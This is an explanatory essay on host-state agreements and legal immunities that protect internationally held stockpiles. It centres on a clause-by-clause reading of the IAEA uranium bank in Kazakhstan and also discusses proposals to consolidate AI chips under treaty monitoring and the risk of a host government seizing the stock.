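# Host-state agreements and legal immunities for internationally held stockpiles, from uranium to AI hardware

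## What it means for an international body to own something on a state's soil

International organisations have no territory, so their property sits on the territory of a state. The state that takes in an organisation, called the host state, signs a treaty with it known as a host-state agreement. This sets the legal status of the organisation's premises, property and staff there. Most of this property is ordinary, such as offices, cars and bank accounts, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material around the world, also owns a reserve of uranium in Kazakhstan. Some researchers have proposed treaties under which states would gather the chips used for advanced AI into a limited number of sites under international monitoring.

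Suppose an international body owns a warehouse of low-enriched uranium (uranium with less than 20% of the isotope U-235; reactor fuel usually has up to about 5%) or a hall of AI hardware (the specialised chips and servers that train and run large AI models). A treaty puts the property off limits to the host state, but the host's police guard the gate because the international body has no police. If the host's government then wants what is inside, it is not obvious what the treaty does. The answer depends a good deal on distinguishing this case from two others that the same treaty has to cover.

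### Who might take the property

An international body's property is easiest to protect against a creditor. If a building contractor sues the body in the host state's courts over a bill he says it never paid, and wins, he still needs a judge to order the sale of its uranium. That same judge must apply the body's immunity from legal process, which bars national courts from hearing claims against the body or enforcing judgments on its property unless the body gives up (waives) the immunity. The judge usually has no stake in the dispute, so this protection is about as reliable as any the law provides.

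A rebel group or an invading army can seize a stockpile without a court order, and it is not a party to the host-state agreement. The agreement helps only indirectly, by obliging the host to protect the site. Zoryana Vovchok, a policy officer at the IAEA, described this arrangement for the agency's uranium bank in a legal study for Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011). The plan that the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in December 2010 made the agency responsible for guarding the uranium against theft, sabotage and capture by force, which it was to do by having the host state guard it.

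Seizure, in the strict sense, is a taking by the host government. Immunity from interference is meant to prevent it by barring every branch of government from searching, requisitioning, confiscating or expropriating the property. But the government that promises this immunity also commands the police, and it may be able to change the law that its judges apply. In December 2025, for example, Israeli police entered a UN compound in East Jerusalem and took away computers and furniture, according to the head of the UN agency concerned, quoted in UN Geneva's *UN strongly condemns Israel's unauthorised entry of UNRWA compound in East Jerusalem*.

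Embassies face the same problem in principle, but a government that raids one exposes its own embassies to the same treatment. *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations* (Dikker Hupkes, 2009), a legal report for a Dutch project on securing the organisations based in The Hague, attributes the success of diplomatic immunity to this reciprocity. An international body has no territory on which to retaliate. Its member states do, but they have to decide to act on its behalf, whereas the protection diplomats get from reciprocity is automatic.

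### The rules of the 1946 Convention

The standard text is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted it on 13 February 1946, and 162 states had joined by early 2016. It covers only the UN, but the IAEA and other bodies have their own agreements that share much of its wording.

Section 2 gives the UN and its property immunity from every form of legal process, wherever the property is and whoever holds it. The UN can waive this immunity, but only expressly and for a particular case, and no waiver extends to execution, the stage at which an officer of the court takes property to satisfy a judgment. The UN can therefore agree to defend a lawsuit and lose it without having its property seized. In return, section 29 requires the UN to provide some other way of settling contract disputes and similar private claims.

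Section 3 restricts what governments can do. It makes UN premises inviolable and UN property immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference, whether by ministers, officials, judges or legislators. Requisition, confiscation and expropriation are different acts. Requisition usually takes the use of a thing, often in an emergency. Confiscation takes the thing itself without payment, typically as a penalty, while expropriation takes title for a public purpose and ordinarily comes with compensation. Because expropriation is also barred, a host that took the uranium would be in breach even if it offered a fair market price.

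Two other details of section 3 matter for stockpiles. First, the protection applies whoever holds the property, so a stock that the UN owned would keep its immunity even in the storeroom of a state-run factory. This is useful because international bodies tend to rent space and hire operators. Second, the protection extends to action by legislators, which bars nationalisation by statute under international law. Within the state, however, police would probably obey a new act of parliament even if it breached the convention. Section 34 partly addresses this risk, because a state that joins the convention is understood to be able to give effect to it under its own law at that time, but parliament could later change that law.

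The second sentence of section 3 refers to the branches of a government and does not mention rebels or foreign armies. The UN takes a wider view of its premises. In a statement on the East Jerusalem entry, the United Nations (2025) country team described them as immune from interference "by any individual or authority". Dikker Hupkes similarly concludes that the ban on entering inviolable premises binds everyone, whether or not they are on official duty. That seems right as a reading of the law, but in practice protection against a militia depends on what the host provides.

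If the host breaks its promise, the UN cannot sue it at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, because only states can be parties to contested cases there. Instead, under section 30, when the UN and a member state disagree over the convention, the UN side requests an advisory opinion from the Court. Such opinions normally bind nobody, but in section 30 the parties agree beforehand to accept the opinion "as decisive", which makes it close to a judgment. However, the Court has no bailiff to enforce the opinion, and section 30 sets no timetable. An opinion may settle who was in the right only months after the host has taken the property. If the property was AI chips, the host will have been running them in the meantime.

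A host can also leave the international body. Under section 35, the convention binds a state for as long as it remains a member of the UN, which in practice means indefinitely. The IAEA's privileges and immunities agreement is weaker because it lapses for any state that quits the agency, which is a much smaller step than quitting the UN. Vovchok advised the agency to write the agreement's terms into the host-state agreement for the uranium bank, which, as a separate treaty, would still bind the host after it left the agency.

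### Inviolable premises are still the host's territory

An embassy or a UN building stands on the host state's soil, contrary to a common belief, and this matters for stockpiles. Inviolability means that the host must stay out of the premises and protect them. Its authorities may enter only with the consent of the head of the organisation or someone whom the head has designated. Dikker Hupkes reproduces the clause that the Netherlands agreed with the International Criminal Court in 2007, which lets Dutch officials presume consent if there is a fire and they cannot reach the responsible officer in time. The Court must also prevent people from using its building to hide from arrest under Dutch law, an obligation that would make little sense if Dutch law did not apply inside.

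The extent of the protected area depends on functional necessity, the doctrine that an international body has the immunities it needs to do its work and no more. Dikker Hupkes argues that the doctrine determines which rooms count as premises, and that every room that counts gets full protection, whether the body is important or minor. The test is how a room is used, regardless of who owns the building, so in a shared building the organisation's own offices are premises while the common lobby and staircase usually are not. On that logic, if a body rented a hall inside a commercial data centre, the hall would be inviolable, but the substation and cooling plant next door might well not be unless the agreement listed them.

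At an extraterritorial site, the host state gives up some or all of its own jurisdiction, which goes further than making the premises inviolable. Writers use the word "extraterritorial" loosely, and Vovchok sometimes applies it to ordinary immunities, but her main example fits the stricter meaning. The IAEA may make its own regulations for its headquarters in Vienna, and Austrian laws that conflict with them do not apply there. Vovchok notes that such sites remain part of the host's sovereign territory and that the local police have a duty to protect them from outside disturbance.

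Vovchok found that giving the uranium bank as much of this status as possible would make it harder to guard the uranium and to decide claims after an accident. States apply their rules on nuclear safety and physical protection to material under their own jurisdiction. Without that jurisdiction, the host would have no legal basis for guarding the uranium, and the IAEA is in no position to guard it itself. A court hearing claims after an accident would also need access to the site to establish the facts, and might not get it. She concluded that the agency would have to restore the host's jurisdiction for these purposes. I see no reason to think the problem is limited to uranium.

 

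So long as the host supplies the guards, a body that shuts out the host's law also weakens its own protection.

### Owned and supervised stockpiles

The international body often does not own the goods, although everything so far has assumed that it does. A stockpile is internationally owned if an international body is its legal owner, and supervised if international staff guard, seal or inspect it while a state or an armed party still owns it.

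Two uranium reserves from the same period differ in who owns the material. At Angarsk in Siberia, Russia set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal supply might fail. The IAEA applies its safeguards there, using accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. But as Vovchok explains, the uranium belongs to the Russian government until it reaches the port of St Petersburg, where title passes through the IAEA to the buyer. In the IAEA's own bank, the agency holds title from the start until delivery.

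The immunities in section 3 of the 1946 Convention cover the organisation's property. If Kazakhstan took uranium from the IAEA's bank, it would be confiscating or expropriating the agency's property. If Russia emptied the Angarsk store for its own use, it would presumably break its agreement with the agency, and inspectors would probably notice, but it would be moving its own uranium. A stockpile that an international body only supervises has seals, inspectors and the state's promise to leave the stock alone, but no immunity from expropriation unless the parties separately agree to it.

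### Why AI chips might end up in a few guarded sites

The fullest proposal for gathering chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would require states to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in declared facilities open to inspection. They argue that inspectors cannot check chips they cannot find, and that the chips now in use lack the security features for reliable remote monitoring. Gathered chips are also easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. This limits breakout, the use of seized or diverted assets to gain a forbidden capability before others can stop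 it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Another reason, given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), is that fewer countries and companies need to take part when there are fewer sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only one, the institute's draft, included consolidation of chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes a narrower idea, a mutually verified data centre for computations that keep each side's data private. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility, not the legal and sovereignty problems that would cause conflict with a host government. Concentrating chips in one place makes them easier for inspectors to count, but also easier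 for the host to seize.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, most of the chips would form a supervised stockpile. Large data centres would stay where they are, in private ownership, with monitors on site. A UN-style immunity would not cover them, because the international body would own nothing there. Governments ordinarily have the power to expropriate companies on their own soil, and they use it to build roads and railways. Scher and colleagues even suggest that the United States might use that power, with compensation, to bring the chips together in the first place. Anyone who wanted to protect the chips by treaty would have to transfer title to an international body or persuade the host to give up its power to expropriate them.

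Whether either step would be worthwhile depends on how well immunities protect property from a government that wants it. There are three views on this. One is that legal status deters seizure, because taking protected property damages a government's relations with every state that has a stake in the promise. Another is that legal status only makes the seizure a breach, so other states must also disperse the stock beforehand and be ready to use force. The third is that immunities restrain courts and creditors, who need legal authority to take anything, but not governments.

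## The uranium bank in Kazakhstan, clause by clause

The IAEA's uranium bank is a good first case for weighing these views because the agency owns the stock outright and the agreement protecting it is public. The bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium in a purpose-built store at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. A country can draw on the bank if it loses its normal supply of reactor fuel and cannot buy more on the market or from another government.

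### How the bank came about

The IAEA's Board of Governors authorised the bank on 3 December 2010. The agency then asked for host countries, and Kazakhstan volunteered on 29 July 2011. Kazakhstan was the world's largest uranium producer, and its Ulba plant had handled nuclear material for more than sixty years, according to the IAEA. After four years of negotiations, the Board approved the host-state agreement on 11 June 2015. Yukiya Amano, then IAEA Director General, and Kazakhstan's foreign minister, Erlan Idrissov, signed it in Astana on 27 August. A technical agreement with the energy minister and a contract with the plant complete the legal framework.

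Kazakhstan ratified the agreement through a statute of 22 December 2016, *On the ratification of the Agreement*, and the agreement entered into force on 31 January 2017. Because of the statute, Kazakh judges and officials can cite domestic law if someone asks them to act against the bank.

Donors gave about $150 million. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) lists $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, $49 million from the United States, €24.4 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. Kazakhstan gave $400,000 and contributions in kind. Amano said at the signing that the money would pay for the bank's first ten years of operation.

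After an open tender in 2018, the agency bought the uranium from Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national atomic company, and Orano of France. According to the IAEA's page on the bank, 32 full cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019, and the other 28 followed on 10 December.

Kazakhstan is landlocked, so uranium bound for most customers has to cross a neighbouring country first. Even if Kazakhstan met all its obligations, it could not guarantee that the uranium would reach a customer. In June 2015 the IAEA signed an agreement with Russia that allows the uranium and related equipment to cross Russian territory in both directions. A transit contract with Tenex, a Russian state company that exports nuclear fuel, followed in September 2018, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*.

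To draw on the bank, a state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets IAEA inspectors check all its nuclear material, and the IAEA Board must not be considering any safeguards problem involving that state. The state pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only to make reactor fuel. According to the Ulba plant, quoted in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, no state had requested uranium since the bank began operating.

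### Ninety tonnes of uranium

The cylinders contain uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine used in enrichment. Everyone gives the size of the stock as 90 tonnes, but the IAEA's page gives this as the weight of the compound, while JAEA gives it as the weight of the uranium alone.

The number of cylinders shows that JAEA is right. The bank's sixty cylinders are standard industrial 30Bs, which may each hold up to 2,277 kilograms of hexafluoride. Uranium makes up about 67.6% of the compound's mass, so a full cylinder holds about 1.54 tonnes of uranium, and sixty hold about 92 tonnes. If the 90 tonnes included the fluorine, each cylinder would be only about two-thirds full, yet the agency describes all sixty as full. The bank therefore holds about 90 tonnes of uranium in roughly 133 tonnes of hexafluoride. The agency describes this as enough for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, which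 could power a large city for three years.

### What the agency owns and whose law applies

The IAEA published the agreement in 2017 as document INFCIRC/916. The parties signed it in English, Russian and Kazakh, and the English text prevails if the three differ.

Article IV treats the uranium, the agency's office in Kazakhstan and the building that stores the uranium differently. The uranium is in the agency's legal possession and under its control. The office is under the agency's jurisdiction as well. The building remains part of the Ulba site. Kazakhstan provides it for the agency's exclusive use at a storage charge of one euro a year, and pays for heating, electricity and staff. The article makes the uranium and the office inviolable, but not the building, although another paragraph limits the reasons for which Kazakhstan may let anyone into it.

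Except where the agreement provides otherwise, Kazakh law applies to the bank and Kazakh courts can hear cases about what people do there, so the bank is not an extraterritorial site. This avoids the problems with guarding and accident claims that Vovchok had foreseen in Yudin. Kazakhstan licenses the plant under its own law, and the plant counts as the operator of the store under international nuclear liability rules, so accident victims would know whom to sue.

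The exceptions to Kazakh law protect the stock. The most important ones closely follow sections 2 and 3 of the 1946 Convention and give the agency's property immunity from legal process and from interference. Because these immunities are written into the host-state agreement itself, as Vovchok had advised, they would still apply if Kazakhstan left the agency.

If the Kazakh parliament nationalised all the uranium in the country, the law could cover Ulba's own stock, but applying it to the agency's sixty cylinders would breach the agreement. Kazakhstan must also notify the agency without delay of any law that might affect the bank, so a seizure by statute would probably come with some warning, though a seizure by presidential order might not.

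The agency's property, as the agreement defines it, includes assets that the agency holds or administers to carry out its functions and the agreement, whether or not it owns them. A supervised stockpile ordinarily has no immunity from expropriation, but a treaty with a similar definition could give immunity to goods that an agency held but did not own. Inspecting or sealing the goods might not be enough, since inspectors do not normally hold the goods they inspect.

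If Kazakh officials took the uranium anyway, Article XVI would make Kazakhstan responsible for their actions and for all the resulting costs. Kazakhstan would be equally responsible for the plant's actions. These costs might well exceed the market price of the uranium, but the agency would still have to recover them from the government that had broken the agreement.

### Entering without the agency's consent

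Nobody may enter the bank to do anything there without the Director General's consent, with three exceptions. Kazakh regulators may carry out their inspections, and the plant's staff may do the work the agency has engaged them to do. Kazakhstan may also act without consent when an actual or threatened emergency or danger calls for immediate measures.

The emergency exception is reasonable because uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, which is highly toxic, and firefighters at a leaking cylinder should not have to wait for the IAEA's permission. However, the exception is looser than the Dutch fire clause for the International Criminal Court, because Kazakhstan does not have to try to reach anyone first. The agreement also does not define an emergency, so Kazakhstan's government decides, at least at first, whether there is one.

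A government that wanted the uranium could announce that terrorists were planning to attack the plant and send soldiers into the store. It would not clearly be in breach until the soldiers moved a cylinder or refused to leave. The emergency would then no longer be a legal defence, because the exception covers only access, and the ban on requisition and confiscation has no exception for emergencies. But the government would have gained time. Other states would have to decide how to react while the host still had a plausible legal explanation for the soldiers, and some would probably wait.

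The main check on abuse is that the plant must log every entry made without consent and report it to the agency as soon as possible. But Ulba is a subsidiary of Kazatomprom, which the Kazakh state controls, so a state company would be reporting on the state. The plant's employees have no immunity under the agreement. Agency officials generally have immunity from arrest, but those who are Kazakh citizens do not. This could make it easier for the state to silence the people best placed to report abuse.

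### Guards and monitoring equipment

Under Article XIII, the Kazakh authorities must keep intruders out of the bank and prevent disorder around it. They must provide whatever police or other protection this requires and, if the Director General asks, enough officers to keep order. The article provides no other guards in case the police themselves are the problem.

Kazakhstan is also responsible for nuclear safety and security at the site. It must apply the agency's standards for both, changing its own laws if necessary, and the agency may send experts to check. These duties should make the store harder for thieves or terrorists to break into, but they do little to protect it from Kazakhstan itself, which employs the guards and knows how the security works.

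Article XIV lets the agency install whatever monitoring equipment of its own it needs to satisfy itself that the bank is protected at all times against natural hazards, unauthorised removal, sabotage and "forcible seizure" (the wording in the English version published with Kazakhstan's ratification law). This list follows the article on storage in the agency's Statute. Kazakhstan must help install and maintain the equipment. The agency may also put its own locks and seals on its property. Installing the equipment does not make the agency responsible for security.

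The agency would therefore probably find out about a seizure quickly. Kazakhstan has promised not to censor or intercept the agency's official communications, and if soldiers cut the connection anyway, the loss of contact would be a warning. But the agency has no force to send. The equipment can at most keep the host from seizing the uranium in secret, which helps only if other governments are prepared to act on the alarm.

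Inspections provide a slower check. For safeguards purposes, Kazakhstan must keep the store separate from the other facilities on the Ulba site. The plant handles a good deal of its own uranium, and without this separation the agency's material would be harder to distinguish from the plant's in the accounts.

### The timetable of a dispute

If the agency and Kazakhstan cannot settle a dispute about the agreement by negotiation or another agreed method, Article XVIII sends it to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. The agency and Kazakhstan each name one, and those two choose the third, who presides. This is better for the agency than the procedure in the 1946 Convention, because it does not require a request for an advisory opinion. Kazakhstan can delay the arbitration a great deal, but it cannot block it by refusing to name an arbitrator, since the President of the ICJ can fill the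 vacancy.

Suppose Kazakh soldiers take over the store on 1 March. The agency spends a month trying to negotiate, then names its arbitrator on 1 April. Kazakhstan has six months to name its own but doesn't. On 1 October the agency asks the President of the ICJ to choose one, and the President does so within a month. The two arbitrators then have six months to agree on a third. If they fail, the agency goes back to the President in May. The tribunal is complete around the beginning of the following June, fifteen months after the seizure, and only then can it start considering the case.

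Article XVIII sets no deadline for the hearing or the decision, and a contested case could easily take another year. Some international tribunals order a party to leave disputed property alone until they decide the case. The article does not mention such orders, and even if the arbitrators believed they could make one, they could hardly do so before they were appointed.

The agency might instead try to move the uranium abroad as soon as it became worried. Article VI exempts its property from export bans, but the agency must send Kazakhstan a list of the goods at least 90 days before any export, and details of the transport and border crossings at least 30 days before. These notice periods are reasonable for a routine shipment, but in a crisis they would give Kazakhstan three months' warning that the uranium was about to leave. Kazakhstan would not have to give notice before taking control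 of the store, and with its police already at the gate, it could probably do so in a few hours.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Host takes control of the store | Probably hours |
| Agency announces transport and border crossings before an export | At least 30 days |
| Agency lists the goods before an export | At least 90 days |
| Kazakhstan's time to name an arbitrator | Up to 6 months |
| Time for the two arbitrators to agree on a third | Up to 6 more months |
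| Hearing and decision | No limit |
| Termination for a material breach | 1 year after notice |

The last row gives the agency's other formal remedy, which is to end the agreement on a year's notice if Kazakhstan commits a material breach. Kazakhstan must then pay to move the bank to another country. This remedy would be useful if the host had neglected the store or kept inspectors waiting, but it would mainly add to the claim for damages if the host had taken the uranium.

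The delay matters far less for uranium than for property that loses value quickly. Uranium in a sound cylinder keeps for many years, so an award made after two years could still return much of what the agency had lost, provided the host had not used or sold it.

### Renewal and the record so far

The agreement runs for ten years from its entry into force, so the first term ends in January 2027. It renews automatically for another ten years unless one side gives written notice at least a year before the term expires. That deadline passed in January 2026, and neither side is known to have given notice. In May 2026 Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, welcomed a plan for cooperation with the agency that runs to 2036, which he would be unlikely to do if Kazakhstan planned to close the bank, their best-known joint project. The agreement will almost certainly continue until January 2037.

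Kazakhstan can lawfully stop hosting the bank by choosing not to renew the agreement. The agency would then have to remove the uranium at its own expense, and the provisions needed to wind up the bank would stay in force in the meantime. A host that only wanted to be rid of the stock would therefore have little reason to break the agreement. Seizure makes sense only for a host that wants to keep the stock, use it or bargain with it.

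Nobody is known to have tried to seize the bank, but that barely tests the agreement. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country, and its national company sold the agency part of the stock. The uranium would also need much more enrichment before it could be used in a weapon. Kazakhstan would quite possibly have left the cylinders alone even if the agreement had contained no immunities, so seven years without a known attempt fit all three views equally well.

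### Kazakhstan's offer to hold Iran's uranium

Governments care far more about Iran's uranium, which Kazakhstan offered to help with in 2026. Before the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% generally associated with weapons. What to do with this material has been one of the hardest questions in the negotiations between Tehran and Washington.

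Tokayev met Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, in Astana on 26 May 2026, and Grossi said that month that Tokayev was open to storing the uranium. On 1 June a spokesman for the Kazakh foreign ministry confirmed that the country was willing to give technical assistance if all the parties first reached the necessary international agreements. The American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) described the offer two weeks later in *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal*.

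The agreement for the uranium bank would not cover this material. In *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026), Robert Cutler, an analyst of Central Asian affairs, wrote that the bank is a real precedent, but that an Iranian arrangement would need new legal documents, financing and custody rules, and probably a separate building.

The text of the agreement supports him. The uranium in the bank must belong to the agency and be enriched to no more than about 4.95%. The agreement allows at most sixty cylinders, and the bank already has sixty. Kazakhstan also could not keep the Iranian uranium in a separate part of the store, because the parties may use the store only to operate the bank.

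New documents could deal with all of this, but Ali Vaez, who directs the Iran Project at the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, told RFE/RL that the main obstacle was trust. Iran regards the uranium as leverage and would want any stock it sent abroad returned if the United States went back on its commitments. Vaez thought that only Russia and China would be credible custodians for that purpose. President Donald Trump had ruled out both on 27 May and wanted the uranium to go to the United States, which Iran refused. Vaez expected that Iran would prefer to dilute some of the material at home and would be unlikely to send all of it away, or to send it all at once.

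Immunity from interference would not give Iran what Vaez describes. It protects whoever controls the stock against the host, so if the IAEA held Iran's uranium in Kazakhstan, the immunity would stop Kazakhstan from returning it to Iran on its own initiative, which would suit Washington. Iran would need a separate promise that the custodian would return the uranium if the United States defaulted, and a reason to believe the custodian would keep that promise under American pressure. A carefully drafted agreement could include the promise, but whether Iran believed it would depend on how Iran saw the countries involved.

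This is one analyst's account of Iranian thinking, and Iran may have had other reasons for keeping the uranium. If Vaez is right, the parties were choosing a custodian mainly by whose side it would take in a crisis. That is weak evidence against the view that legal status is what keeps valuable property safe, because the negotiations never reached the point where anyone had to write the immunities.

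People in Oskemen had more immediate worries. Daulet Asanov, an environmental scientist who monitors industrial hazards in the city, told RFE/RL that other states or organisations might take an interest in the uranium and that even drones could now destroy infrastructure. Another local expert expected a hostile public reaction, since the low-enriched uranium already stored there had caused concern. The bank's agreement requires the host to protect against such dangers, and uranium enriched to 60% would need much more protection.

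By the autumn the offer had made no visible progress. A new war with Iran had broken out on 28 February 2026, and most of the fighting had stopped without a settlement. Inspectors could not verify how much of the uranium had survived the bombing of 2025 or where it was. On 11 November, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) quoted Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, saying Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material". Ten days later, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over the stockpile. At the start of December 2026, the parties still had not reached the agreement on which Kazakhstan's offer depended.

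## The view that legal status makes seizure too costly

People who trust legal status argue that a host government considering seizure will usually value its reputation, its partners and the benefits of hosting more than the property. They do not claim that a treaty can physically stop soldiers. Much of the thinking behind this view comes from the 2000s, when diplomats considered putting whole enrichment plants, as well as fuel stocks, under international control. An enrichment plant is a harder test of the view than a fuel bank because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs.

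### The IAEA's experts on a host that breaks out

In June 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, asked a group of experts whether states could share uranium enrichment plants instead of each building its own. The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), estimated that an existing plant might need only a few months to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

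They also described how a host might break out. Its government would create a political emergency, expel the foreign staff, and then leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Leaving the treaty would end the host's safeguards agreement, and the host would run the plant alone.

The experts thought a multinational staff would make seizure harder. Staff from different countries watch one another, so nobody can easily divert material without the others' help. A host that wants them out has to expel them openly. At the very least, a breakout would alienate the host's partners and warn other governments. The experts hoped the warning would come within the three months they thought a response would need. A multinational staff protects a working plant better than a warehouse of sealed cylinders, which needs few people.

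They also saw protection in "intertwined activities", of which the enrichment company Urenco is an example. Urenco designed its plants in Britain, made its centrifuges in the Netherlands and did its centrifuge research in Germany. If one of the three governments withdrew from the treaty on which the company is based, that government could keep its existing plant running but would struggle to make centrifuges for a new one.

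The IAEA group wrote very little about host-state agreements. Privileges and immunities in the host state are one of ten matters it listed for the founders of a joint plant to settle. The experts put more weight on additional promises by the host, which could give up its right to leave the NPT, agree that safeguards would continue if it did leave, or agree to return the equipment and materials. They thought the risk of breakout depended on how well the partners could enforce such terms, and they wanted the partners, the IAEA, the other NPT members and the UN Security Council to have responses ready. Their report therefore supports the idea that a host can have too much to lose by seizing a plant, but it treats immunities as only a small part of the reason.

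### Germany's enrichment sanctuary

Frank-Walter Steinmeier, then Germany's foreign minister, expected much more of legal status. He suggested in a September 2006 interview that a third country could provide a site for a shared enrichment plant, with a status like that of the UN in New York. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the interview in *Enrichment under UN monitoring proposed*. Germany formally proposed the idea to the IAEA in spring 2007 and later named it the Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project.

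A group of interested states would set up a company to build and run the plant, and no single state could hold a majority of it. According to Glaser's *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2009), the host would not belong to the group. An existing manufacturer would supply the centrifuges as a "black box" that only it could open and maintain. The IAEA would regulate the plant and decide when enriched uranium could leave it. The host would transfer enough immunity to the agency to protect the plant "from any potential interference by the host state or others", in the words of Germany's *To Ensure Access to Nuclear Fuel Supply and Enrichment Services* (2008).

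The company would own the plant, so an immunity that covered only the agency's property would have left the centrifuges open to seizure. Germany's plan therefore protected the site. The host might still try to expropriate the company on paper, but the host's officers could not lawfully enter to collect the machines. The same method could help protect privately owned AI hardware.

As Germany worked out the details of its plan, the host appeared to give up less. Shortly before Germany presented the plan in Vienna in February 2008, the IAEA's *Germany Outlines Multiparty Approach to Nuclear Fuel Cycle* described the agency as receiving "sovereign rights over the territory". In May, in the IAEA's *Assurer l’accès au combustible nucléaire et à des services d’enrichissement* (2008), Germany wrote that the host would hand over the administration of the area and certain sovereign rights. By September,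 in the IAEA's *Projet de sanctuaire multilatéral d’enrichissement (MESP)* (2008), it said that the host's law would apply on the site in principle, except where the agency replaced it with its own rules, as it can in Vienna. The host could also tax the companies there, which Germany offered as an incentive.

The agency would be responsible for licensing, inspections and export controls on the site. Germany accepted that the agency did not have the staff to issue every licence, and suggested that it delegate this work to the host until the plant opened, or to the centrifuge supplier's home country. But the agency would still supervise the plant day to day, so that the host could not gain undue influence over it.

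Germany wanted the plant, which was never built, to be in a politically stable host country with good infrastructure, a clean record under the NPT and no enrichment industry. In a 2009 survey of such proposals, Yudin doubted that a country meeting all these conditions would be willing to give up the territory. Glaser counted the plan among the more unrealistic ones. He thought the host's reward would be mainly political, since it would have no part in the enrichment business.

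### What extraterritorial status adds to immunity

In the volume that Yudin edited, Vovchok found no legal barrier to making the uranium bank an extraterritorial site, but questioned whether this would be necessary or practical. For instance, it would give immunity to officials who worked there, but the agency's inspectors usually have immunity already.

Extraterritorial status also adds less protection against seizure than its name suggests, because immunity from interference already forbids the host to confiscate the property anywhere in the country. Extraterritorial status mainly removes the host's lawful reasons to enter the site. At an ordinary plant, the national regulator can enter, find fault and suspend the licence, so a government can stop production without confiscating anything. At the German site, the host's regulator would have had only the powers the agency delegated to it,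 and an order to shut down the plant would have been an obvious breach. This protection matters much less for a store of cylinders, which has no production to stop.

A host cannot hand over safety and physical protection so easily. Guards need a legal basis for their work, and Vovchok points out that the IAEA's own safety rules make the state take full responsibility for safety and free the agency from liability. The agency also has no national regulator or emergency services to license the operator, approve transport and respond to accidents.

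Safety also affects the choice of host. According to Vovchok, the IAEA's secretariat recommended putting the bank at an existing enrichment or fuel-fabrication plant, where workers could empty and refill a damaged cylinder. This is sensible, but it places the uranium with people who know how to use it. By contrast, Germany preferred a country without enrichment, which would have found a seized plant hard to run.

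### Why governments keep treaties

These proposals rest on a more general theory of why states obey international law. Louis Henkin, an American international lawyer, observed in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that nearly all states keep nearly all their obligations nearly all the time. He thought they did so partly because they wanted orderly relations with other states, and partly because international obligations became part of their own law and their officials' habits.

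In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that governments comply with treaties partly out of habit. Reconsidering each treaty constantly would take too much time and effort, so officials follow the existing rule until someone gives them a strong reason not to. On this account, many breaches come from vague wording or weak administration, and few are deliberate. States also depend on international organisations for so much that they value being members in good standing.

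Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar who uses economic methods, makes less generous assumptions in *How International Law Works* (2008). He treats states as purely self-interested and argues that they keep their promises because of reputation, reciprocity and retaliation. A state that breaks its word gets worse terms in later agreements because others trust it less. Its partners may also stop keeping their own promises, or punish it even though doing so hurts them too.

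An international body with no territory has little ability to retaliate in kind, so deterrence depends more on the host's concern for its reputation. Domestic law can also deter seizure if the host has made the agreement part of it, because a minister who wants the property must then break the law or ask parliament to change it. A seizure also needs the cooperation of police commanders, plant managers and perhaps customs officers. If they are used to treating the site as off limits, some will ask for written orders, and the plan may leak.

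A host that seizes the property also risks losing the benefits of hosting. These may be economic, such as rent, jobs or the taxes in the German plan. Kazakhstan gains mostly international standing. Hosting can also improve a country's security, because governments with staff and property at a site have a reason to care whether anyone attacks the country around it. The IAEA experts included trade benefits and security guarantees among the inducements that states might offer in such arrangements. These benefits deter seizure only if they continue after the property arrives, because a host that has already received all of them would not lose any by seizing it.

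### When seizure pays

The argument can be written as an inequality. Seizure pays when

**V × s > L + p × P**

V is the value of the asset, and s is the share of that value the host can use. L is the host's legal and diplomatic losses, including the lost rewards of hosting. P is what the host loses if it is punished, and p is the probability of punishment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stock is worth 100 and the host could use or sell 60% of it. Without an agreement, a host that seizes the stock loses 10 in rewards and 5 in trust, so L is 15. There is also a 10% chance that other states would impose a punishment of 100. The host gains 60 and expects to lose 25, so it should take the stock.

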